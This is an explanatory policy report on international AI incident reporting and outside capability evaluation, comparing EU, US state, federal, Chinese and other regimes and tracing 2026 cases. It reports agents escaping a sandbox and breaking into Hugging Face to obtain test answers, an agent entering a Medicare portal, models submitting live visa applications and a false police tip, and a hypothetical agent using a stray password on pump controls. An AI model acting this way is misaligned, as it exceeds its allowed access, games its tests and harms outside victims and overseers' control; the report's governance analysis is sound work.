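# Prospects for international AI incident reporting and third-party capability evaluation

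## What are AI incident reporting and third-party capability evaluation?

AI incident reporting means telling an authority when an AI system has caused harm, nearly caused it, or acted outside the limits its operator set. Third-party capability evaluation means someone other than the developer tests what an AI model can do. Both practices have precedents in older industries. Airlines and nuclear plants report accidents and faults to public bodies, and outside accountants check companies' books. In AI, most of the effort concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Companies increasingly run these models as agents, which take actions on a computer as well as writing text, and can do kinds of damage that a chatbot cannot.

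### From hazard to incident

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body whose members are mostly wealthy democracies, has proposed definitions for use across countries. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, call an event an AI incident if the development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems leads to harm, directly or indirectly. Four kinds of harm count:

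- injury or harm to people's health, mental health included
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

An AI hazard is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to one of these harms. A serious incident involves a death or comparably grave damage.

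A hypothetical case shows how a hazard can lead to a near miss and then an incident. A contractor uses an AI agent to update the billing software of a town's waterworks. The agent can read a file that contains an old password for the pump controls, and it is good at finding and using such passwords. This is a hazard that nobody has noticed. One night the agent gets stuck on its task and logs in to the pump controls. An engineer sees the session and cuts it off before any setting changes, which makes it a near miss. A month later the agent does the same thing with no engineer on watch. Two pumps stop and the town has no water for a day, which makes it an incident.

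Definitions of an AI incident differ. Perset and Aranda classify near misses as hazards, so an "incident" always involves actual harm. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, count near misses as incidents, as the safety literature in other fields does. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), voluntary guidance from the US standards, signals intelligence and cybersecurity agencies, defines a "control incident" by the AI agent's conduct. The term covers significant uninstructed action by an agent that compromises its operator's limits or human oversight, whether or not anyone outside the company is affected. The event that the engineer at the waterworks cut off was therefore a near miss in the OECD's terms and, very probably, a full control incident in the US agencies' terms. The choice of definition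 affects how many reports an authority receives and whether any arrive before someone is hurt. Here, "incident" has the OECD's meaning, and a near miss is an event that caused no reportable harm but could foreseeably have done so.

### How a reporting regime works

A complete regime takes a case through six steps: detection, classification, notice, investigation, correction and the sharing of lessons.

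An incident can be reported only after someone notices it. At the waterworks, that could be the contractor, whose logs record what the agent did, or customers whose taps run dry. NIST, NSA and CISA advise companies to monitor their own agents and to open a channel for reports from affected outsiders. Outside reports matter even more for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) point out that open weights make it harder for the original developer to observe incidents, and they want reporting to cover the whole chain of companies that deploy a model.

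The company then classifies the event. Each law sets its own threshold of harm, so the same event may be reportable in one place but not in another. The classification also depends on the cause. If a criminal had planted a hidden instruction telling the agent to stop the pumps, the agent's action would not count under the US guidance as the primary cause of a control incident, because an adversary had directed it.

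Proposals differ on whether companies should have to report near misses. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, would leave most near misses to voluntary channels. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) warns that broad duties could produce so many reports that the important ones get lost. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the research organisation GovAI, recommends making near-miss reports mandatory. The Forum represents the companies that would have to report, but its point about volume holds for any authority with a small staff.

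Notice is the report itself, which goes to a particular authority by a deadline. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) proposes 29 items for the report, of which seven are compulsory: a title, a description, the AI system's connection to the event, the identity of the person reporting, supporting material, the severity and the type of harm. The date, the country and the name of the AI system are optional, which is surprising for a form meant to let countries compare cases, although national authorities can require more.

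The effect of a reporting deadline depends on when the clock starts. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, distinguishes the time of the event from the times of detection and notice, and gives the example of a false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October, which was fairly quick after detection but more than two months after the event. If a deadline is very short, the company may not yet know the cause when it has to report. The Frontier Model Forum warns that requiring a finished analysis by the deadline will either produce premature and unreliable reports or put an unrealistic burden on reporting companies.

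Investigation means preserving the logs, reconstructing what the agent did and finding out why. The developer or an independent body can do this. The contractor then corrects the problem by removing the password, limiting what the agent can reach and checking that the new limits hold before switching the agent back on. An authority may check that this happened. The OECD framework gives no guidance on corrective action, and the Frontier Model Forum notes that a duty to report does not by itself give anyone the capacity to respond.

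Finally, the lessons have to reach people who were not involved, so that they can avoid repeating mistakes such as leaving a password in a file. The Forum's member companies have had an agreement since March 2025 to exchange information on vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. The Forum distinguishes this exchange, which is continuous and runs in every direction, from incident reporting, in which a company reports to an authority after a particular event. GovAI wants regimes to ensure that lessons routinely spread across the industry.

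Learning and punishment are conflicting aims for a reporting system. A pilot who expects a fine for an honest report, for example, will tend not to file one. Wei and Heim compared reporting systems in nine US industries, including aviation, nuclear power and healthcare, and concluded that systems serving both purposes are rare. They suggest building separate systems, such as a voluntary one for learning and another that can lead to an audit.

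### How an outside evaluation works

According to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), developers decide who gets access to their models for testing and what form that access takes. An evaluator may only be able to send prompts and read the answers, or may also see the company's own test results and how its safeguards work. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) argues for fuller access because it reduces false negatives, which are tests that miss a real danger.

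Next, the evaluator writes down what the test should measure, chooses tasks, decides how to prompt the model and score its answers, and runs the test. For the model behind the waterworks agent, an evaluator might build a mock computer network, leave passwords exposed in it and count how often the model finds and uses them. A low score could mean only that the evaluator prompted the model badly. Evaluators therefore work on elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full ability with suitable prompts, tools and number of attempts. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, warns that without elicitation, evaluators can seriously misjudge what a model can do.

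The evaluator then reports its findings and must judge how much to publish, because a detailed account of a test for skill in biological weapons could help somebody build one. The Canadian AI safety institute favours being open about a test's purpose and method but withholding dangerous data and ways around a model's safeguards, according to a summary of its piece by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI).

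In the last step, the developer decides whether to release the model, add safeguards or hold it back, and a regulator may intervene where the law allows. This step is the least settled. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds little consensus on how developers should disclose the results of outside assessments or act on them.

An audit is broader than an evaluation. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as rigorous outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, with deep access to non-public information. Besides testing models, auditors might interview staff, inspect the company's security and look at how it uses models internally.

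### Why outsiders want reports and tests

The developer of a model usually knows more about it than anyone else. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, a paper the think tank IAPS worked on with Noam Kolt of the University of Toronto and others, starts from the fact that governments and the public need safety information that companies hold.

The Frontier Model Forum names regulatory penalties, legal liability and the loss of a competitive edge as reasons for companies to keep such information to themselves. Hoefer explains that a plaintiff or prosecutor could use a candid report's account of what failed and what the engineers knew at the time. This risk has led to interest in safe harbours, which are legal promises that a candid report will not be used against the reporter, or only within limits. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) argues that companies still decide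 how, when and what to report after an AI agent breaks out of its limits.

Testing raises a similar difficulty when companies assess their own safety, which Brundage and colleagues describe as "grading their own homework", a practice with a poor record in other industries. The developers also see some value in outside checks. Frontier Model Forum (2025) says their purposes are to confirm safety claims, apply independent methods and add expertise. But an outside assessor's independence depends on the terms it works under. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* cites research on early audits in which the developer chose and paid the "external" assessor, set the scope and could sometimes veto publication of bad results.

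Evaluators can use incident reports to decide what to test for. After the waterworks case, for example, a test for the misuse of stray passwords would be an obvious addition. Brundage and colleagues propose that a serious incident should trigger a fresh review of the developer, because the incident may overturn an earlier audit's conclusions. A good test, in turn, can expose a hazard before it causes an incident. Tests will not catch everything, because some abilities and uses come to light only after release, and this is one reason Wei and Heim give for incident reporting. Tests can also go wrong, as happened several times in 2026 when agents under evaluation broke into real companies' systems.

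### Who takes part

Developers train the models. Other companies deploy them in products, as the contractor did, and often hold the records of what happened.

AI institutes are government bodies that test advanced AI, such as UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI signed the federal guidance of October 2026 under a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The Trump administration has officially called AI "super intelligence" since September. An institute does not necessarily have a regulator's powers. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists gaps in British law, including no statutory powers to access models and no mandatory incident reporting.

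Ten members formed a network of such institutes in November 2024: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and it focuses on testing methods. China is not a member.

Private evaluators, such as METR and Apollo Research, test models by arrangement with developers. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) notes that such work typically happens when a frontier company opts in or pays for it. Regulators can enforce a legal duty. The main regulator for general-purpose models in Europe is the European Commission's AI Office. Some US states have their own regulators.

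The OECD writes definitions and runs the AI Incidents Monitor, which gathers cases from news coverage, but it cannot compel anyone to report. A United Nations advisory body has called for a global incident reporting system, but Wei and Heim found that international institutions had not yet put one into practice as of July 2025.

### Why borders matter

Suppose a developer in the United States trained the model behind the waterworks agent, the contractor runs it from a data centre in Ireland, and the town is in Kenya. Kenyan officials can see that the taps are dry, but the logs are in Ireland, and the people who know how the model learned to search for passwords are in the United States. Kenya would normally need help from abroad to get the logs or learn what the developer knows. A waterworks in Peru may also be about to install the same agent, and a report shared only within Kenya would not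 warn it.

The OECD's work on definitions is meant for cases like this. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* says that shared terms give regulators in different jurisdictions the same reference points while leaving each free to choose which incidents and hazards to cover. Perset and colleagues add that countries could learn from harm elsewhere in time to prevent a repeat, and that aligning national schemes later would cost more than aligning them from the start.

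A country that uses an AI model built elsewhere may have no laboratory able to evaluate it and little leverage over the developer. It can accept the developer's claims or rely on someone else's evaluation. If every country insisted on its own evaluation, developers would face many overlapping demands, and the few skilled evaluators would duplicate one another's work.

### What would count as operational

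Announcements of international cooperation on AI are common, so it helps to fix in advance what a functioning regime would need. "Operational" here means that a regime has all five of the following:

1. an agreed trigger, so that a company can tell which event or which model brings the duty into play
2. a named recipient and a deadline
3. routine use on real cases, beyond pilots and exercises
4. exchange across a border, so that reports or test results reach the authorities of another country
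5. a consequence for non-compliance

This working test does not come from any law or standard. It applies to evaluation as well as reporting. For evaluation, the trigger might be the planned release of a model above some level of capability, and the consequence might be a fine or a bar on release.

The fifth condition is the most open to dispute. The US aviation regulator runs at least eight voluntary reporting programmes for people who work in the industry, and a purely voluntary scheme for AI could also teach its members a good deal, even though it would fail the test. The condition is kept because a developer's reasons to stay silent, such as the risk of lawsuits or lost customers, are likely to be strongest in the most serious cases.

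## Which AI incidents must be reported today, to whom and how fast?

As of July 2025, according to Wei and Heim, only China and the European Union required companies to report incidents involving general-purpose AI. California followed in January 2026, and New York and Illinois will do so at the start of 2027. At the federal level, the United States has only voluntary guidance and a demand from the White House. Nearly all of these regimes specify who receives reports and by when. They differ most in which incidents must be reported. Several set the threshold so high that they may not have covered the best-known incident of 2026, in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face.

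### The European Union

The EU's AI Act contains two reporting duties, one for general-purpose models and one for high-risk systems, and both rest on the same definition of a serious incident. Under Article 3(49), an incident or malfunction of an AI system is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to any of the following:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
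- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined. In the waterworks example, the town's day without water is surely a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, but a lawyer could argue that it was not irreversible, because the water came back. Every item on the list also describes harm that has already happened, so a near miss does not count.

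Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to "keep track of, document and report, without undue delay" the relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). The Act presumes systemic risk in any model whose training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Providers must report to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The duty has applied since August 2025, but the AI Office has had the power to enforce the rules only since 2 August 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The law firm Latham & Watkins puts the maximum fine for failing to report at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

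"Without undue delay" contains no number of days. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI supplies some. The Code is a voluntary document from July 2025, and companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it and Meta refused. Its Safety and Security chapter sets a deadline for the first report according to the type of harm:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
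- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model)
- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations

The reporting period starts when the company learns that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to start it. The first report covers the harm, the chain of events and the company's response, as far as the company knows them, while root-cause analysis can come later. The company sends an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report is due within 60 days of its resolution. This staging largely answers the Frontier Model Forum's worry about deadlines that force companies to guess at causes. Companies report near misses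 only as supporting data, when they have noticed a pattern of them that seems connected to the serious incident.

The Code's list includes cybersecurity breaches, but the Act's does not. Signatories have therefore promised to report a kind of event that the law may not require them to report.

The Commission has also published a form for these reports and, according to act legal, says that filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing. This gives companies some reassurance but much less protection than a safe harbour, since it does not stop anyone from using the facts in a report against the company that filed it.

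The other duty, in Article 73, binds providers of high-risk AI systems, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025). These systems include software for screening job applicants and AI components of medical devices. Providers must report to the authority of the member state where the incident happened, normally within 15 days, but within ten days for a death and two for a disruption of critical infrastructure or an infringement that affects people in several countries. The Commission's draft guidance, as the law firm Hunton summarises it, counts wrong classifications, sharp drops in accuracy and system downtime among the malfunctions that can lead to a reportable incident. The duty would therefore cover failures much more ordinary than runaway agents, as long as one of the four harms follows.

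Hunton gives August 2026 as the original start date. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025 to lighten EU digital law, moves the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 for stand-alone uses such as recruitment and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Article 73 applies only to high-risk systems, so it has little to apply to before then. For now, the main EU reporting duty is the one in Article 55.

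### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 covers developers of frontier models, which the law defines as models whose training took more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's figure. These developers must report a "critical safety incident", which can be any of four things:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or tampering with or theft of them, that results in death or bodily injury
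- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
- a frontier model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to get round controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour and demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk"

Under the law, a catastrophe is a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also have contributed in one of a few ways, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

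The developer must report the incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, according to the statute's text on the legal database Counsel Stack. If the developer finds an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, but only from developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Smaller companies that train frontier models must also report, but they face no fine under this law if they don't.

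The Office of Emergency Services must also send the legislature an annual report on the incidents it has reviewed, according to *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in the State of California's official register of agency reports. The first report is due on 1 January 2027.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on the same day. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The act defines a critical safety incident as California does, but requires reports within 72 hours, or 24 hours if danger is imminent. Reports go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. eWEEK's *NY Governor Seeks AI Safety Via RAISE Act Signing* puts the penalties at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

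New York's 72-hour deadline may not always fall before California's 15-day one, because the two periods may start at different moments. Under the governor's memo of December 2025, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), the 72 hours start when the developer determines that a critical safety incident has occurred. California's 15 days start at discovery. Suppose a company notices strange behaviour on the first of the month and its lawyers take three weeks to conclude that the behaviour qualifies. On the memo's wording, New York's deadline would fall on about the 25th. California's might already have passed, depending on whether "discovering" an incident means seeing the event or recognising what it is. New York's new office can make rules, so it could settle when the 72 hours start.

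The reports can be very short. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, reports in New York must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. Members of the public can also file reports. Davis Polk, another law firm, notes that the New York office can approve federal laws or guidance as an alternative standard for incident reporting.

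Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the beginning of 2027, with a 72-hour deadline and what Fischer and Presta call essentially the same definition. A Chinese legal commentary, Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), says the Illinois act explicitly covers model development, but that the main disclosure duties in the American state laws still attach to deployment. It says these laws cover work inside the laboratory indirectly, through assessments of the risks of internal use and yearly outside audits. The duty to report critical safety incidents is a partial exception, because none of its four categories requires the developer to have released the model. A report must also state whether the incident involved internal use, which implies that such incidents are in scope.

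### The US federal government

No federal law clearly requires a company to report that its AI agent has broken out of its limits, as Fischer and Presta note. Older laws on cyber incidents do not fill this gap, because they generally require the organisation under attack to report. For example, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 will give operators of critical infrastructure 72 hours to report a substantial cyber incident, but the rules to put it into effect were still pending as of September 2026, according to *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules* (Poireault, 2026).

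Hoefer reports that in October 2026, after Anthropic disclosed a set of unintended actions by its models, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force told developers that they "must immediately disclose" such incidents and repair any damage without delay. No statute backed this instruction. Within days, the Force assigned Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, to work out how companies should report to federal officials.

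The next day, NIST, NSA and CISA published their ten voluntary practices. The last three concern reporting: coordinating with the people affected, notifying the government and sharing information with the public. The practices apply mainly to organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision.

The definitions in this guidance are much broader than those in the state laws. An event can be a control incident without injury, financial loss or an outside victim, and even if the operator only implied the limits that the agent compromised. A control near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming one.

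The agencies also distinguish control incidents, in which the AI system is the source, from ordinary cybersecurity incidents, in which a computer system or its data is the target. One event can be both, but an agent may cause a control incident without hacking anything, for example by making unauthorised payments, moving machinery without permission or contacting outsiders on its own initiative. Hoefer's example is an Anthropic model that was supposed to practise on a copy of a government form but instead submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website.

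The agencies are not entirely consistent about the threshold. The press release for the guidance (NSA, 2026) describes control incidents as significant actions "with real-world impacts that are outside of the user's intent", but the guidance itself also counts actions that affect nobody outside the company. A developer that followed the press release would report fewer events. The guidance also leaves a severity scale for future work, so two companies could reasonably disagree about what is "significant".

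### China, South Korea and Japan

China has the shortest deadlines. Its national rules on cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025, give an ordinary network operator four hours to report an incident above a set level of severity to the provincial cyberspace authority, and give an operator of critical infrastructure one hour. An incident qualifies if, for example, it causes a direct loss of more than 5 million yuan (about $700,000). The rules cover harm from software defects as well as attacks, so they could apply to a malfunctioning AI system. They also include a modest safe harbour, under which an operator that took reasonable precautions and reported promptly can receive a lighter penalty or none.

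A separate Chinese regulation, in force since 2023, covers generative AI services. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, correct the model and report the matter to the authorities. The provider must also report users who use the service for illegal activities. These rules are mainly about what a model produces and how people use it, so an agent that escaped from a test would be covered, if at all, by the cybersecurity rules. The operator of the network it damaged would then have to report the incident.

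South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations must assess risks, maintain a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents, and submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The Act sets no deadline for reporting an individual incident. The maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the government has promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines.

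Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 places no reporting duty on companies. It directs the government to investigate cases in which AI has infringed people's rights. Companies are supposed to cooperate but face no penalty if they refuse.

### The regimes compared

The table leaves out South Korea and Japan, which have no duty to report individual incidents.

| Regime | Trigger | Recipient | Deadline | Near misses | Internal testing | Maximum penalty |
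|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 55 (general-purpose models with systemic risk) | Serious incident | AI Office; national authorities where appropriate | "Without undue delay"; 2, 5, 10 or 15 days under the Code | No | Disputed | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| EU, Article 73 (high-risk systems, from December 2027) | Serious incident | Authority of the member state concerned | 2, 10 or 15 days | No | Only tests in real-world conditions | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
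| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent danger | Only certain deception by a model | Yes, with an exception for tests designed to elicit deception | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act, and Illinois, SB 315 (from the start of 2027) | As in California | New York: Department of Financial Services. Illinois: a state agency | 72 hours; in New York, 24 hours for imminent danger | As in California | As in California | New York: $1 million, then $3 million |
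| US federal practices (voluntary) | Control incident or near miss | NIST, NSA and CISA | "Immediately", on the White House's demand | Yes | Yes | None |
| China, cybersecurity rules | Cybersecurity incident above a set severity | Provincial cyberspace authority | 4 hours; 1 hour for critical infrastructure | No | No special rule for AI | Fines under the Cybersecurity Law |

### Was the Hugging Face breach reportable?

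In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests and confined the models to a sandbox, an isolated environment with no internet access. Agents built on two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a powerful unreleased one, exploited a previously unknown software flaw to get out. They then broke into Hugging Face, a public platform for AI models and datasets, to get the answers to the test. OpenAI disclosed this publicly and notified the AI Office, but this doesn't mean it was required to.

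California officials said the breach fell short of the state's threshold, according to GovAI. Arnold and Llerena are less certain in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026), the fullest legal analysis. Their analysis applies equally to the duties that begin in New York and Illinois in 2027, because the three state laws share a definition.

Three of the four categories don't apply because they require actual harm. The breach looks like a loss of control, for instance, but the statute covers only a loss of control "causing death or bodily injury", and nobody was hurt. That leaves the deception category, which applies only if all of its conditions are met.

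The agents may have used "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer", since they got past OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass the test with stolen answers. But this could also be read as using every means available to finish the task, and when Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, it was not publicly known whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. The deception must also occur outside a test "designed to elicit this behavior". This condition is arguably met, because OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking within a closed environment and, as far as Arnold and Llerena knew, did not plan for an attack on a real company.

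The hardest condition is that the event must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena think a breach with limited financial harm and no injuries is far from an event that kills dozens of people. But the law's description of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control, and the Hugging Face breach involved both. The breach was not catastrophic in scale. Whether it "demonstrates" a greater risk of a much larger event is a matter of judgement, and a company would naturally favour the reading that requires no report.

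Arnold and Llerena object to the test's design as well as its high threshold. The state laws make the first report depend on whether an agent deceived anyone and what its behaviour implies about future risk, but people usually learn these things from an investigation. Their objection seems right, and it makes the California officials' conclusion weaker evidence that the breach was unimportant.

In the EU, whether the breach had to be reported depends first on the harm it caused. Fischer and Presta note that it arguably fits none of the four results in Article 3(49) of the AI Act, since it caused no death or injury, no disruption of critical infrastructure, no infringement of fundamental rights and no serious harm to property. The Commission's guidelines include cybersecurity breaches among serious incidents, but they are not binding. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates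 AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, conclude that this breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

Whether this incident counts as reportable under the Act depends mostly on whether the harm to property was "serious", a question of fact for which the Act gives no figure. The agents imposed real costs on Hugging Face, and the phrase "directly or indirectly" covers consequences such as the cost of repairs. If the agents had reached personal data, the item on fundamental rights might also have applied, because EU law treats data protection as one of those rights. OpenAI's position is weaker than a non-signatory's would be, because the Code it signed explicitly lists serious cybersecurity breaches and allows five days to report them.

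The same doubt arose over a later incident known as RubyGems. A Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI filed no formal report about it. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (2026) notes that the law is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be to require a report.

The other EU dispute is about testing. The Act does not apply to research, testing or development of models before they are released on the market, and its definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models in that phase. Huxiu regards this exclusion as a structural gap because runaway models are often still being tested. The lawyers in Constantin's report likewise argue that the exemption puts testing outside the Act.

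The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, finds it unclear how this exception applies when a model escapes from a supposedly contained test and affects real systems. The Act's definition of real-world testing favours OpenAI. It describes a temporary test of a system "for its intended purpose" outside a laboratory to gather data, and OpenAI did not intend to run such a test. Read literally, the Act covers a company that deliberately tests an agent on the open internet but not one whose agent reaches the internet through poor containment. A court might well reject that result because it rewards carelessness.

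There are other ways round the exemption. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that the Act may cover models that a company never releases to the public. One of the Act's recitals gives this some support by treating a model as on the market once the provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service, unless the use is purely internal, is not essential to any product or service for others and does not affect people's rights. A model that helps to run a company's commercial service could therefore be covered even if no customer has direct access to it. A model used only in testing is harder to cover. GPT-5.6 Sol may be easier to cover than its unreleased partner, because the exemption ends once a model is on the market.

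The exemption is likely to matter longer than the dispute over harm. A breach that did enough damage would clearly be serious, but if an unreleased model caused the breach during a test, the company could still argue that the Act did not apply. The European Parliament and the member states could amend the Act to remove the exemption, or a court could narrow it.

Under the US federal guidance, the breach was a control incident because nobody had instructed the agents to leave the sandbox or attack Hugging Face, the action was significant, and it defeated OpenAI's controls. It would have been a control incident even if the agents had left the sandbox without touching anything outside it. But NIST, NSA and CISA published their definition three months after the breach, and companies are not legally required to follow it.

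## How were the AI incidents of 2026 discovered, reported and investigated?

Hugging Face discovered the July breach itself when it noticed intruders in its systems. It published what it knew on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI told it that the intruders were OpenAI's agents. Other AI incidents of 2026 also came to light irregularly, through companies' searches of old test logs, outside researchers' work and a newspaper's questions. According to GovAI, the public has learned of recent incidents only from independent research, AI companies and their victims, and government evaluators, even though several jurisdictions already require reports.

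In every case with usable dates, most of the delay came before the developer had noticed anything, when no reporting deadline would normally have been in effect.

### Dates and delays

The table below compares the Hugging Face breach with five other cases. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public data. Outside researchers say OpenAI's agents also targeted RubyGems, a public software registry. Three Anthropic models broke into three organisations' systems during hacking exercises. The visa applications and the false police tip described above also came from Anthropic's models. Google's Gemini hacked three companies during a test by an outside laboratory.

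| Case | Event | Developer's detection | Notice to the victim | Notice to an authority | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 19–20 July | 20 July | Hugging Face told law enforcement by 16 July; OpenAI told the EU's AI Office, date unclear | 16 July, by Hugging Face; 21 July, by OpenAI |
| OpenAI: Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 15 September, when the victim told Australia's signals intelligence agency | By 24 September, when the prime minister criticised OpenAI |
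| OpenAI: RubyGems | May | Unclear | Unclear | No formal report to the AI Office as of 18 September | 11 September, by outside researchers |
| Anthropic: test breaches | From April | 21–30 July | Unclear | Unclear | 30 July, by Anthropic |
| Anthropic: visa applications and false police tip | July (tip); unclear (visas) | Late September (tip) | Early October (tip) | Early October, to the police (tip) | October, by Anthropic |
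| Google: Gemini | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | After nearly two months, when a newspaper asked |

OpenAI's technical report of August gives the fullest chronology of the Hugging Face case. On 17 July, after reading Hugging Face's public notice, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether its own data was safe. Two days later, OpenAI's monitoring flagged odd activity inside its own network, which nobody at first connected with Hugging Face. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored and asked the company about them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials while dealing with the break-in, and its investigation had also found OpenAI's server name.

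Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report, puts the delay at roughly ten days. By OpenAI's dates, the notice came nine days after the intrusion began, and eight of those days had passed before the alert. OpenAI then told Hugging Face within a day and a half, which is faster than any deadline for AI incidents discussed above, except the 24 hours that some US states allow when danger is imminent. Hugging Face could seek help without waiting for OpenAI, and it wrote in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

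The Medicare case went much worse. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government tabled in parliament. The agent got in early on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, and the company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at 2.42 am on 10 September.

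Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) gives the delay as 84 days, counting from the American date of the breach to the Australian date of the email. In a single time zone, the delay was 83 days. Up to 54 of those days passed before OpenAI had documented the breach, and at least 29 passed afterwards. OpenAI has said that it wanted to finish its investigation first and that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. The staged reports in the EU's Code of Practice are meant for this situation.

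OpenAI sent its email to an inbox for security tips from the public, which staff checked once a day. Services Australia's security team saw it almost 36 hours after it arrived. The team confirmed the weakness on 15 September, and the agency told the Australian Signals Directorate, the signals intelligence agency, that day. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about it nine days after the email. According to Bot Mutiny, Services Australia first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September, although OpenAI had offered a briefing in its first email. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI took too long, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). His complaint was justified, but the government itself lost another 12 days. A single official contact point for AI incidents, staffed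 around the clock, would have prevented most of that delay.

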